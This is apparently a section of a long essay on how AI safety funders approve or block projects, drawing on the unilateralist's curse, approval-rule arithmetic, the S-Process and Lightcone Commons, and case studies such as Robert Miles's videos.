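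The Long-Term Future Fund sent Green-Lowe's group a standard rejection in March 2024. Thirteen months later, one of the fund's managers told him he thought the group was publicly confusing the problem of unreliable AI systems with the problem of AI that might kill everyone. The manager also feared that the group would trade honesty for political influence. Green-Lowe could have addressed this concern about misrepresentation if he had heard it earlier. He cited three recent articles in which his group had written openly about extinction, but got no direct answer. Two months later, he announced that the group had stopped work.

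Green-Lowe advises medium-sized donors to investigate for themselves, perhaps by paying an analyst about $50,000 for three months' work. These donors would often consider projects that large funders had already refused, and would need to know how many of those funders had reached their own conclusions. One evaluator for the Survival and Flourishing Fund told Green-Lowe that he was not a Washington insider and had mainly deferred to people there.

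## Approval rules and the opposite error of blocking good projects

If five funders turn down a project because one of them warned the others, only one has judged it harmful. In a 2013 working paper, Bostrom and colleagues describe this kind of case as the reverse of the unilateralist's curse. When any one member of a group can stop an initiative, the most pessimistic member decides, and too few initiatives go ahead.

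### When anyone can block

Bostrom and colleagues take their example from Norse myth. Hel, the goddess of the underworld, promised to release the god Baldr if everything in the world, alive or dead, wept for him. Everything did except one giantess, so Baldr stayed in the underworld. More ordinary examples are a rehearsal that needs the whole cast and a treaty that takes effect only when every signatory ratifies it. Bostrom and colleagues call these cases formally equivalent to the original curse with the sign reversed.

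The same arithmetic applies when every agent must approve an initiative. An initiative worth V* goes ahead only if all N agents estimate its value as above zero, which happens with probability (1 − F(−V*))^N. If the initiative is worth +1 and the errors are standard normal, one agent approves it 84 percent of the time. Two agents both approve it 71 percent of the time, four agents 50 percent and twenty agents 3 percent. Better initiatives are blocked less often, and one worth +2 gets past five agents 89 percent of the time.

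The same correction applies in reverse. An objection changes the outcome only if everyone else is in favour, so a would-be blocker should estimate the initiative's value on that assumption. With four agents and the bell curves that Bostrom and colleagues used for founders, each agent should block only when their own estimate is below −1.

Funders can end up requiring unanimous approval without giving anyone a formal veto. Suppose a funder likes an application but isn't sure, asks four others, and declines if any of them objects. Declining is easier because a funder who ignores a warning will take the blame if the project goes wrong. If all five funders do this, the founder needs all of them to approve, whereas one would have been enough if they had never spoken to each other.

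### Five evaluators and three rules

Under a champion rule, a project goes ahead if at least one evaluator approves it. Under a majority rule, most must approve, and under a veto rule, a single objection stops it. The table shows the chance that a project gets funded when five evaluators judge it independently, with standard normal errors, and each approves if their estimate is above zero.

| Rule | Harmful project (V* = −1) | Good project (V* = +1) |
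|---|---|---|
| Champion (one of five) | 58% | over 99% |
| Majority (three of five) | 3% | 97% |
| Veto (all five) | 0.01% | 42% |

The majority rule makes few mistakes of either kind. The rules between it and the extremes also do better than the extremes. If two approvals are enough, 18 percent of the harmful projects and over 99 percent of the good ones get funded. If four are required, 0.3 percent of the harmful projects and 82 percent of the good ones do.

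When good and harmful projects are equally common, the champion and veto rules each produce an average value of 0.21 per application, compared with 0.47 for majority rule. A single evaluator would produce 0.34, so five evaluators do worse than one if they use either the champion or the veto rule.

Whether the champion rule or the veto rule does better depends on the mix of applications. If nine in ten are good, the champion rule gains 0.84 per application, nearly as much as majority rule (0.87), while the veto rule gains 0.38. If nine in ten are harmful, the champion rule loses 0.42 per application, while the veto rule gains 0.04, slightly less than majority rule (0.07).

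The best rule also depends on how much damage a harmful project does. Suppose again that good and harmful projects are equally common, and that the stakes don't affect how well evaluators can tell them apart. The veto rule then beats a majority only if a harmful project's damage is at least 18 times a good project's benefit. The champion rule beats a majority only if the damage is less than an eighteenth of the benefit. Some campaigns aimed at legislators may meet the first condition, and many reading groups probably meet the second.

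A majority vote also takes more staff time, since at least three people have to judge each application, while under a champion rule the first approval is enough. For a $10,000 grant, the extra reading may cost more than the mistakes it prevents.

### When evaluators talk or think alike

If the five evaluators share everything they know and each adopts the average estimate, they all reach the same conclusion, so the choice of rule doesn't matter. Problems arise when they share only part of what they know. A funder who asks colleagues "do you have any concerns?" hears the objections but not the enthusiasm, and if any objection is decisive, each colleague effectively has a veto.

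Funders can avoid much of this by asking colleagues only whether they expect serious harm. Suppose a funder approves projects on their own estimate unless any of four colleagues expects serious harm, meaning an estimate below −1. The funder then has a 1 percent chance of funding the harmful project in the table, compared with 16 percent if they asked nobody, and a 77 percent chance of funding the good one, compared with 84 percent.

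When evaluators share errors, the approval rules produce more similar results. The next table assumes that half of the variance in their errors comes from a common source, such as the same expert or influential essay.

| Rule | Harmful project (V* = −1) | Good project (V* = +1) |
|---|---|---|
| Champion | 41% | 98% |
| Majority | 11% | 89% |
| Veto | 1.5% | 59% |

A majority of five evaluators who think this much alike is only a little better than one evaluator working alone.

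The effect of a shared bias depends heavily on the approval rule. If all five evaluators underrate every project by half a standard deviation, the champion rule still funds over 99 percent of the good projects and majority rule funds 83 percent, but the veto rule funds only 16 percent. A cautious field that also lets a single objection block a project compounds its caution, and it may not realise this because each evaluator is only slightly pessimistic.

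### Where real funders fall on the scale

A single dominant funder behaves like one evaluator, or like a majority if its staff vote. The number of people who propose the same harmful project hardly matters, because the same funder judges every proposal. But if the funder is wrong about a whole category, no project in that category gets money, and applying again doesn't help. A rule that excludes a category has the same effect. According to *SFF is very suboptimal*, a 2026 post by one of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's evaluators, the fund recently tried eligibility policies meant to avoid supporting a large fraction of advocacy projects.

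Uncoordinated donors are at the opposite end, because any one of them can pay for a small project. In effect, they follow a champion rule with as many potential champions as there are donors. With a hundred independent donors, even a project worth −2, which each donor would reject about 98 percent of the time, would find a backer about 90 percent of the time.

Regranting deliberately creates champions by having a funder give individuals their own budgets. On Lightcone Commons, a funder can appoint "direct grantors" who make grants immediately and without anyone's agreement. If a grantor gives a project $10,000 and evaluators later recommend funding for it in a funding round, the first $10,000 of that recommendation goes back into the grantor's budget. The funder chooses whether grants first get a personal review, a short staff checklist or no check.

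The budget limits how much money a regrantor can waste, but it limits harm poorly, because the damage a community project does may have little to do with its cost. A $10,000 grant could pay for briefings to half a legislature. The refund also rewards regrantors for backing projects that at least one other person will like, even if someone else has good reason to fear them.

### How the S-Process works

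The S-Process, short for "Simulation Process", lets several evaluators with different views divide one pot of money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) described the steps when it announced a round of grants, and they have changed little since:

1. The funder recruits evaluators, whom the fund calls Recommenders.
2. Each Recommender enters a curve for each project they evaluate, showing how much good every further dollar would do. The curve normally falls, since a project has less use for its second $100,000 than for its first.
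3. Software takes the Recommenders in turn and gives the next slice of money to whichever project that Recommender values most at that point.
4. The Recommenders vote on which projects to discuss, talk them over and revise their curves, and the software divides the money again.
5. The funder enters similar curves for the Recommenders themselves, which determine how much money each one directs, and can adjust the final amounts.

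In an invented example, Ana, Ben and Chloe each have $40,000 to direct, and each gives $10,000 per round. Ana thinks the best use of the money is a translation that needs $30,000. Ben and Chloe think the translation would do harm, and prefer a course that needs $60,000. All three would spend anything left over on a summer camp. After three rounds, Ana has fully funded the translation, and Ben and Chloe have fully funded the course. All three give their last $10,000 to the camp. The translation gets its full $30,000, even though two of the three evaluators think it harmful, because Ben and Chloe can withhold only their own shares.

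Lightcone Commons uses the same principle with many funders. Evaluators rank projects in the order they would fund them, and funders make similar lists, which can include projects, evaluators or both. If one funder would give a project up to $100,000 and another up to $150,000, they split the first $100,000 in proportion to their total budgets, and the second pays the remaining $50,000 alone. Anyone can withdraw until the end of the round, when funders commit to paying within two months.

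The S-Process is therefore closest to a champion rule, by design. The Survival and Flourishing Fund explains in its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) that the system favours projects that at least one Recommender is excited to support over projects that excite everyone. The results fit that description, with roughly a third of the listed projects getting their entire recommendation from one of the round's three groups of Recommenders. AI Safety Camp, for example, got $200,000 from the group concerned with freedom and nothing from the other two. The other groups may not have objected, though, and may have run out of money after funding projects they liked better.

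Requiring a recommender to be "excited" about a project greatly reduces the risk. Recommenders can't afford everything they think slightly good, so a project has to beat the others on somebody's list. Suppose that, because of this competition, a recommender backs a project only if they estimate its value above +1 instead of above zero. Five independent evaluators would then fund the harmful project worth −1 only 11 percent of the time, and would still fund the good one 97 percent of the time. A limited budget makes each evaluator demand stronger evidence before acting alone, much as Bostrom and colleagues recommend.

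This protection weakens as money becomes plentiful. If the estimate needed for funding fell to +0.5, the harmful project would go ahead 29 percent of the time, and at zero it would again go ahead 58 percent of the time. The budget was still tight in the 2026 round, since Mowshowitz would have been happy to see his choices get vastly more than was available. But he expects a lot of new money from people who sell shares in Anthropic and OpenAI, and the S-Process has nothing besides a tight budget to keep the standard up.

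### Whether an objection counts

An evaluator who thinks a project is harmful can try to persuade its champion during the discussions, or try to persuade the funder, who may give the champion less money to direct or change the final amount. The funder can also increase a grant. In 2023 Jaan Tallinn, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main funder, gave $1 million to an MIT research group for which the S-Process recommended $223,000.

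In 2025 the fund also added a simulated Recommender whose curves averaged everyone else's. Averaging lets an evaluator who sees little value in a project reduce its share, but the simulated Recommender directed only $3.58 million of the $34.33 million recommended, or about a tenth.

Recommenders can also publicly disown a recommendation, which the fund marks with an asterisk. Two projects have asterisks in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 list. One Recommender disowned a $30,000 recommendation for Zig Zag Technology, and at least two disowned a $667,000 recommendation for the company Ovelle Bio. The simulated average Recommender supplied $108,000 of the Ovelle Bio money, so strong support from some evaluators outweighed the objections. Outsiders can't tell whether either project would have received more without the objections.

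Lightcone Commons gives participants no way to block each other's grants. It may refuse to pass a grant through its own charity or company, but the funder can then pay the recipient directly. Every funder must approve their own final allocations before a round closes, and when one changes an allocation, the others may respond. In theory, a funder could hold up the round over a grant they disliked, but Habryka, who runs the platform, could then remove that funder.

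Evaluators who object to a project on the platform can let every funder and evaluator read their reasons and comment on them before anyone commits money. This is better than five funders each rejecting a project in private, because a champion can answer a written objection and the other participants can judge the answer. However, the fees reward warnings less than recommendations. Evaluators receive 2 percent of the money that funders give on their advice, so an evaluator who spends two days showing that a project would do harm earns nothing directly, though funders may trust them with more money later.

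An objection also depends on the right person reading the application. *SFF is very suboptimal*, a critique of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, complained that Recommenders had to look at 150 to 200 applications in 2026, that they lacked information professional grantmakers have, and that nobody follows an applicant from year to year. The fund's organisers replied that Recommenders had to form opinions on only 50 of roughly 200 proposals. The fund planned for twelve Recommenders in its main round. If each evaluated only 50 proposals, the average proposal would get three evaluations, and the person who knew why a founder's last project collapsed might not be among the three evaluators.

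Lightcone Commons allows evaluators to ignore applications outside their expertise, which should improve the evaluations they write. But an evaluator who ignores a project can't warn anyone about it. However, a screening team reads every application on arrival and tags it for the evaluators.

### One large funder or many small ones

Supporters of concentrated funding base their case partly on the unilateralist's curse. If a hundred funders can each pay for an outreach campaign and ninety-nine think it harmful, the campaign still happens when the remaining one pays for it. A small group of grantmakers can also share private information about applicants that a hundred donors could not safely share, and can consult leading experts who wouldn't have time to advise all of them.

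Supporters of dispersed funding reply that funders should consider the error of blocking good projects as well as the curse. A small group of funders who share friends, advisers and theories will miss the same good projects, and their refusals may end them. Supporters add that a central refusal prevents less harm than it seems to, because a determined founder in a fashionable field like AI can often find a rich stranger who likes the idea. If so, a funder who quietly rejects a dangerous plan has mostly lost the chance to talk the founder out of it or help make the plan safer.

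How independently funders judge matters more than how many there are. Ten regranting organisations that ask the same three experts are closer to one funder than to ten, so Mowshowitz's worry about correlated mistakes applies even to a field with many funders. But ten donors who read each other's reasoning before deciding may avoid most of the harmful grants that ten isolated donors would make.

A few independent funders bring most of the benefit for good projects:

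| Independent funders | Harmful project (V* = −1) finds a backer | Good project (V* = +1) finds a backer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 84% |
| 2 | 29% | 97% |
| 3 | 40% | over 99% |
| 10 | 82% | over 99% |

After the third funder, each additional one does little except give harmful projects another chance at funding. This is the best argument for a modest number of funders, but it assumes that they disagree only through random error. If the first three all dismiss a kind of project because of a shared theory, a fourth who rejects the theory may be worth more than the other three together. A field with ten like-minded funders would therefore gain more from an eleventh who thinks differently than from another like them.

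The better arrangement also depends on the type of project. Even some people who want more centralised funding for AI safety support experiments with dispersed grantmaking in fields where a mistake does less harm, such as global health. Within AI safety, too, letting fifty donors choose among reading groups is likely to do little harm, but it is worth funders talking to each other before any of them pays for a first translation or a briefing for legislators.

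### Shared screening and separate choices

One compromise is for funders to share information about harm and agree not to support projects that most of them consider dangerous, while each decides independently which of the others merit funding. An early group of individual donors in effective altruism planned something similar. In another version, a central team removes clearly bad projects from a public list, and anyone can fund the rest.

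Suppose there are five funders, and a project goes ahead if at least one likes it and none expects serious harm (again, an estimate below −1). The harmful project then gets funded 3 percent of the time and the good one 89 percent. If it takes two such warnings to stop a project, the figures are 15 percent and over 99 percent. A simple majority vote funds the harmful project about as rarely as the one-warning rule and funds the good one more often (97 percent), so these figures alone are not a reason to prefer screening to voting.

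Unlike a vote, screening can treat projects that seem ineffective differently from projects that seem harmful. Suppose a course is harmless and one funder in five thinks it excellent, because that funder expects AI to develop in a way the others consider unlikely. The course would lose a vote but pass the screen, and if the lone funder is right, it may be the most valuable thing any of them paid for. Donors are also more likely to accept a rule that sometimes stops them than to let strangers vote on all their giving.

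If all the screeners make the same mistake, it affects every participating funder at once. For example, if they all believed that public campaigning harms other AI safety work, no campaign could get money from any participant, as if the field had a single dominant funder. The screen would need a narrow definition of harm, reasons that applicants can see and answer, and some screeners from outside the usual circle. It would also help if warnings lapsed after a year unless renewed, because a founder may fix the problem.

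Lightcone Commons already has most of what such a scheme needs, including one pool of applications, a team that reads all of them, and a place for written objections. It lacks only a rule that lets objections delay or block a grant. Habryka left that out deliberately because he wants people who strongly disagree with each other to use the platform. They might still accept a mild version. If two evaluators wrote that a project would do serious harm, the platform could hold the grant until the project's champion replied in writing, and then let the champion's funder decide.

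## The objection that caution suppresses useful initiative

A rule that holds a grant until its champion answers an objection does little harm when the objection is sound, but a mistaken objection delays the founder by weeks, and some founders will give up. Critics of caution think these losses outweigh the harm that funders prevent. They cite history, the few projects that achieve a great deal, the kind of person who heeds a warning, and how little time may remain before AI becomes very powerful.

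### The record of people who acted alone

Bostrom and colleagues raise the historical objection themselves. They imagine a "backtest" in which everyone in the past had followed the principle of conformity, and concede that the world might not have turned out better. Mavericks and dissidents began much of what people now regard as progress, often while their contemporaries disapproved and institutions tried to stop them.

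One of their two explanations is that people may remember the successes of those who acted alone better than the failures, perhaps because the successes were rarer but more extreme. Suppose that of 100 people who acted alone, five each did 50 units of good and 95 each did 3 units of harm. Together they did 35 units of net harm, but a history book would mostly describe the five.

Under the other explanation, acting alone has done good overall, and past scholars may have deferred so much to authority that the curse brought them closer to the right amount of independence. Suppose five scholars could each publish an idea worth +1, their errors have a standard deviation of 1, and out of deference each publishes only if they estimate its value above +1.5. Each would publish it 31 percent of the time, but the chance that at least one does is 84 percent. If they also raised their thresholds by 1.1,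 about the right correction for five unbiased people, the chance would fall to 25 percent. Bostrom and colleagues accept that their principle would make things worse in a group that already leans against independent action.

They suspect that science no longer leans that way, since scientists now win prizes for originality. It is less clear which way the AI safety field leans, because its funders advertise for founders and say they tolerate failure, while people on its forums warn newcomers about the curse.

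*The unilateralist's curse is mostly good* makes the stronger claim that in most areas the benefits of acting alone far outweigh the costs. The post lists pressures that still hold people back, including conformity, loyalty to friends, the punishment of dissenters, and the difficulty of finding better ways to do things. On this view, the principle of conformity would hold them back further. The post adds that where special caution is justified, as with weapons technology, people already understand the danger, so anyone who opposes an action should argue that it would cause a specific harm.

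The post's four examples are Stanislav Petrov, Oskar Schindler, Ignaz Semmelweis and Harriet Tubman, and most of them fit the model badly. Schindler protected Jews from the Nazis, and Tubman led enslaved people to freedom. Their opponents did not share their aims, so the disagreement did not come from an error about the common good. A commenter makes the same point about Galileo and the Pentagon Papers, and adds that the curse is a better argument within effective altruism, where similar ideas of the common good attracted most members. Petrov was a Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be a false alarm. He helped prevent an irreversible action rather than starting one, so his case supports letting one person stop a dangerous action.

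Semmelweis is the closest example, because his colleagues also wanted their patients to live. But he tried handwashing on his own unit, where he could measure infections and stop if they rose. A cautious adviser would have told him to do the same, and his colleagues' mistake was to ignore the result.

Other commenters disagree about whether the past is still a guide. One thinks that acting alone is good until it isn't, because some new technologies could end human history. In this commenter's view, if one person had not invented the machine gun, somebody else would have done so slightly later, but nobody could make up for an invention that killed everyone. Another replies that people in every age could have said this about their own time. Community projects are rarely inventions of that kind. They are better described by a further comment that a piece of writing achieves nothing unless many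 people choose to read it and agree with it. This protects the public from most bad essays and videos, but much less from a bad briefing that only a few legislators need to believe.

The post's demand for specific harms is reasonable, and funders can meet it. The curse gives a founder a reason to find out what others think, but it doesn't show that a particular translation or campaign is bad, so an adviser who cites only the curse has given the founder no specific objection to answer.

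### Rare successes and rare disasters

Some small-grant funders think their work resembles seed investment more than university admissions. A university wants all its students to be good, because students learn from each other and its reputation depends on the average. A seed investor can do well despite 99 failures if the hundredth company becomes Facebook. One advocate of this approach, whose company won an ACX Grant after two other funders turned it down, thinks the best projects often look unpromising at first. The advocate also admits that impact is much harder to measure than a start-up's returns, and that funders with few bad grants may find it easier to raise money.

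The advocate accepts that a grant, unlike a seed investment, can do more damage than it cost, but thinks this matters only if the worst projects are bad enough and common enough. The table illustrates this with two sets of 100 projects and a screen that stops 75 percent of the harmful projects but also rejects some projects that would have succeeded.

| | Mild harms | Severe harms |
|---|---|---|
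| Great successes | 1 worth +1000 | 2 worth +1000 each |
| Harmful projects | 4 worth −100 each | 3 worth −1000 each |
| Projects with no effect | 95 | 95 |
| Total if the funder backs everything | +600 | −1000 |
| Total if the screen loses 10% of successes | +800 | +1050 |
| Total if the screen loses 50% of successes | +400 | +250 |

When the harms are mild, the screen prevents 300 units of harm, and each percentage point in its chance of rejecting the one great success loses 10 units of expected value. It is therefore worth using only if that chance is below 30 percent. When the harms are severe, the screen prevents 2,250 units, more than all the successes are worth together, so it is always better than no screen. It is better than funding nothing only if it lets through more than 37.5 percent of the successes. These totals leave out the cost of the grants and of the evaluators' time.

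Whether a screen can stay under 30 percent depends on how well the evaluators judge. Suppose that a great success looks to them like a project worth +1, that a harmful project looks like one worth −1, and that the funder declines a project if any of four evaluators estimates its value below −1. If their errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 1, they would stop 94 percent of the harmful projects and 9 percent of the successes. In the mild case, that raises the total from 600 to about 890. If haste doubled the standard deviation, they would still stop 94 percent of the harmful projects but also half of the successes, and the total would fall to about 480. A funder without time to screen well may do better not to screen at all, as long as it is right that the harms are mild.

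Nobody knows which column describes AI safety projects. If each project has a 1 percent chance of being a great success, 37 percent of funders who back 100 projects will see none, and those funders can't tell whether they chose badly or were unlucky. Very bad projects are just as hard to count. In the mild case, only six projects in 1,000 worth −1000 each would cancel the whole gain.

Some philosophers think that such disasters are more likely than people in effective altruism usually assume. The movement holds that the best charities do many times more good than average ones, and these philosophers argue that by the same reasoning the worst do many times more harm. A project's effect is the product of many factors, such as how many people it reaches and how much it changes each of them, so a few projects have enormous effects, which can be negative as easily as positive. A founder who takes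 on an important task may also displace someone who would have done it better, and the loss can then be as large as the success would have been. So funders shouldn't judge a type of project by its best example. Public campaigning, for example, could do harm overall even if almost every campaign did some good.

People in the field also disagree about how much harm a small AI safety organisation can do. Some think it is hard to make things much worse when the whole economy is pushing AI forward, except by starting a new AI developer or a toxic advocacy group. Others reply that some of the leading AI companies grew partly out of the AI safety community. A course or talk that inspired such a company could have had a very large effect, though whether that effect was bad depends on where the same people would otherwise have worked.

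*A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* quotes Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, as saying that most work that touches AI policy has "a high chance of being negative". He thinks this covers most AI work, because even technical research affects policy. If he is right, evaluators must estimate how large the harm could be, as Zhang's doubts about longtermist grants also imply.

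Such estimates can go badly wrong. *Changing the world for the worse* compares two rules for AI safety: taking big actions only when reasonably certain that the result will be good, and acting whenever the expected value is positive, even with a significant chance of a large negative effect. The post considers which rule a parent who doesn't know you would want you to follow. It favours allowing for error, because a single factor can dominate an expected-value calculation and probability estimates in uncertain subjects are often wrong. This is a good reason to distrust a founder who justifies a risky campaign with one very large number. It has little bearing on a reading group, which isn't a big action under either rule.

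### Who takes the advice

80,000 Hours expects that cautious people, "the folks who least need this advice", are the most likely to take its warnings to heart. It calls the subject demotivating, and one of its biggest concerns is that the article will discourage people from starting valuable projects.

A warning prevents little harm if only people who are already cautious heed it. Suppose ten people could start the same project, which is worth −1. Five are bold and act on any positive estimate, and five are cautious and act only if their estimate is above +1. The chance that at least one of them acts is 62 percent. A warning that leads only the cautious five to raise their threshold to +2 lowers the chance to 58 percent. If the warning instead made the bold five as careful as the cautious five were originally, the chance would fall to 21 percent.

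The warning does the most damage to plans that only one person has. A cautious founder with a good plan worth +1 would start it half the time before the warning but only 16 percent of the time after it, and nobody else would start it instead.

There is some anecdotal evidence that this happens. One founder has described dropping a project after more experienced people objected. The founder was not convinced by their reasons but thought their experience should count for more than a personal impression. The principle of conformity recommends roughly this, and nobody can now find out whether the project would have done harm. Todd's case is different because he decided against a Chinese translation for reasons he found persuasive himself.

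80,000 Hours describes people who held back because they thought somebody else was already doing the work, not because they feared doing harm. Several told it that they didn't want to start a local effective altruism group because one already existed, but the existing group soon became neglected or inactive. 80,000 Hours also believes that announcing its own careers research delayed others in the movement from starting something similar. A funder could help such people by publishing which groups are still active.

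*I would have solved alignment*, a LessWrong post, argues that people in AI safety suffer from loss aversion, so they give more weight to the fear of making the risk worse than to the hope of reducing it. It says most of them would do more good if they stopped worrying about speeding up AI and asked only how to reduce the risk. But speeding up AI may itself increase the risk, so people trying to reduce it have some reason to worry about that. The post doesn't measure how many people the fear has stopped from acting.

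The experiments by Lewis and colleagues suggest the opposite, since participants usually acted alone too often despite their fear of blame. But the participants were all given a decision to make, so an experiment of that kind can't include someone who read a warning and never developed a plan.

Nobody appears to have counted the projects that warnings have stopped. A survey could ask people why they dropped projects they had considered, and whether anyone had predicted harm or they had only imagined that someone would. Without that evidence, the best remedy is to say which projects a warning covers. 80,000 Hours does this for whole fields, and also warns readers against letting perfectionism and worries about reputation get in the way of useful work. People who write about the curse could say whether their warnings cover reading groups and small courses, where cautious people usually worry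 more than the risk justifies.

### The cost of waiting

In 2026 some people in the field have argued that donors should give much faster. They expect money from AI companies and their staff to transform the field's finances, but not for a year or more, and they say a dollar given before then buys more than it will in 2028. The American midterm elections in November 2026 will influence what politicians say about AI for years. Organisations need time to earn officials' trust, and recruits need time before they can do useful work. Meanwhile, good projects wait three to six months for a funding decision. They want individual donors to fund new projects now, including public campaigns that large institutions find too risky, so that large funders will have something to expand later.

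The argument is strongest for training and recruitment, where a six-month delay sets back everything that follows by six months. It is weaker where the advocates rely on the advantage of being first, because a bad idea that comes first has the same advantage. One of their examples is Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose 2024 essays, *Situational Awareness*, made the idea of an AI race more prominent. He influenced how officials and investors think, but many people in AI safety regard the race as a hazardous framing. The plan to let large funders expand whatever exists has a similar weakness, because they might expand a mistake.

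*Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker* gives reasons for both speed and caution. Stein-Perlman writes that speed is sometimes crucial and that spending money can itself be a way to learn. But he also reports that almost all his well-informed friends regret their donations from before the last few years, and he thinks waiting is generally worth more than giving sooner for donors who know little now and will know more later. He advises against rewarding people who bring opportunities only when they have become urgent, since applicants would learn to wait until the funder had no time to check.

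Whether a funder should favor speed or accuracy depends on the mix of good and harmful plans. Suppose that good plans are worth +1 and harmful ones −1, and that a funder approves any plan with a positive estimate. A quick reading gives estimates whose errors have a standard deviation of 2, and a longer check reduces this to 1. The delay reduces the benefit of good plans but not the damage from harmful ones.

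| Plans that reach the funder | The check is worth the delay if good plans lose less than |
|---|---|
| Nine in ten are good | 20% of their benefit |
| Half are good | 36% of their benefit |

If half of the plans are harmful and each does three times as much damage as a good plan does good, a funder who relies on quick readings does net harm on average. Funding nothing would be better, and checking the plans first would be better still unless the delay reduced the benefit of good plans by more than 43 percent.

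Advocates of fast giving are probably right about most community projects, where harm is rare and small. In April 2019 Habryka applied this reasoning to a $10,000 grant for a student of machine learning. According to the Long-Term Future Fund, he was less confident about it than about any other grant he recommended in that round, but he was comfortable with fewer checks because it was the smallest and seemed unlikely to have large negative consequences. Delay does the most damage to a campaign timed for an election, but such a campaign could also do some of the greatest harm. A donor can pay for its preparation at once and release the money for publicity after two people who know the legislators have read the message, which takes days rather than the months that the advocates complain about.

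### Robert Miles's videos

Cautious funders might have refused the grant to Robert Miles for his videos explaining AI safety. ARM Fund writes that its team, then at the Long-Term Future Fund, was the first to fund them. At the time, other funders were sceptical of public technical communication outside academic papers and dense blog posts. The team wanted to learn whether such videos could work, and now considers the grant one of its better ones.

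Miles's videos already averaged about 20,000 views, and those he made for the larger channel Computerphile often passed 100,000. He told the fund that he wanted technically minded young people to see AI safety as a real field with hard problems and jobs. In the previous round, he had also asked for money to work with RAISE, a group building an online course. Habryka doubted that RAISE's product was any good and preferred to support Miles's own videos, though the grant left Miles free to choose. The fund first gave him $39,000, and *Long Term Future Fund September 2020 grants* records a further $60,000.

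An outside review, *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021), found that the nine videos Miles made in the two years after the first grant averaged 107,000 views. It rated the grant "more successful than expected". The reviewer thought the important question was whether the videos produced researchers, donors or wider social change, and called the answer uncertain.

Later evidence suggests that Miles's videos led some people to become researchers. *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* (Abramovitch and Austin, 2025) estimated that people had watched his videos for about 31.6 million minutes, at a total cost of roughly $1 million over ten years. That is about 32 minutes per dollar, compared with about 8 for paying YouTube to promote existing videos. When Abramovitch asked around 50 people about AI safety YouTubers, all of them named Miles first, and three said they worked in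 AI safety because of him.

These figures are rough. Miles had not yet replied when they were published, so the cost is a guess based on his grants, and the viewing time assumes the average viewer watches a third of a video. Several other creators' figures needed correcting. Michaël Trazzi, who also makes AI safety videos, complained that the estimate of his viewing time was wrong by a factor of ten. He also thinks people name Miles first because Miles started earliest and shows his face. The 50 people were probably mostly insiders, so the survey would have missed anyone the videos put off. The three who credit Miles with their careers might have found the field another way.

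A further clue comes from a survey by AI Safety Support, which helped people enter the field. In a comment on *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field building insights*, an organiser estimates from the timing of the responses that half the respondents came from Miles's audience. If so, his viewers included many people who wanted to do more than watch his videos.

A survey at a live event also suggests that public communication can change minds. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that at a Harvard book talk, the audience's median estimate of existential risk from advanced AI developed unimpeded rose from 50 to 70 percent. People who knew least about the subject changed their views most. But the audience had chosen to attend, many already thought the risk high, and the survey had no control group or later follow-up.

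The evidence makes it likely that the grant did good and very unlikely that it did serious harm, but it is weaker evidence against screening. ARM Fund doesn't say whether the sceptical funders feared that the videos would do damage or just expected them to achieve little. A rule that stops only projects from which somebody expects serious harm would probably have let Miles through, while a majority vote on merit might not have. Miles also consulted researchers, as cautious advisers recommend, and released one video at a time. The fund gave him a modest sum first and more after seeing the results.

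The same review covers Kocherga, a meeting place in Moscow for people interested in rationality and effective altruism, which received $50,000 after the EA Meta Fund, a sister fund, turned it down. Its organiser said the grant kept it open until 2020, when it became financially independent, and that a year later it was running 8 to 12 online events a week. The reviewer judged it to be as successful as expected, but noted that someone who doesn't know Russian would find it hard to assess.

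Of the 23 grants in the review, 11 did at least as well as expected, six fell short or failed, and six left too little public information to judge. The reviewer thought this might be the right amount of risk. But the lowest rating was "not successful", with no category for harm, and a brief web search would rarely have found harm. The reviewer also left out five grants because of possible conflicts of interest. Ozzie Gooen, who came up with the idea for the review, had received grants from the fund.

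### A case for more caution

The closest comparable case in which caution would have helped is 80,000 Hours' early promotion of earning to give, which many people still associate with the organization. Like Miles, its founders brought unfamiliar ideas to a wide audience when the movement was small. 80,000 Hours now says that it hired too quickly and put marketing and outreach ahead of working out what it had to offer.

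Effective altruism's association with earning to give may have done more harm later. Sam Bankman-Fried, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, said he was earning to give. After FTX collapsed, prosecutors charged him with fraud in December 2022. 80,000 Hours calls the episode a huge setback for the reputation of every area he had claimed to help. It would have hurt effective altruism anyway, because he was one of the movement's largest donors, but a public that already thought of the movement as a plan to get rich and give the money away had more reason to see him as typical of it.

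Miles explained problems that researchers had already described, and could correct a mistake in the next video. 80,000 Hours publicised a recommendation that it was still testing, through journalists whose articles it couldn't revise. A few months of private trials with students might have shown which advice it would stand by, though it would have lost some early attention. Refusing to fund the organisation would have been a much worse response, since it later corrected the advice and published some of the most useful warnings about such mistakes.

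Earning to give is still an imperfect test of funders' caution, because no funder foresaw the harm and refused. A better test would follow projects that one funder rejected as harmful and another then funded. Such projects exist. Zhang found donors backing plans that the Long-Term Future Fund had turned down. He reports an outcome only for the applicant whose history worried him, and that worry proved unfounded.
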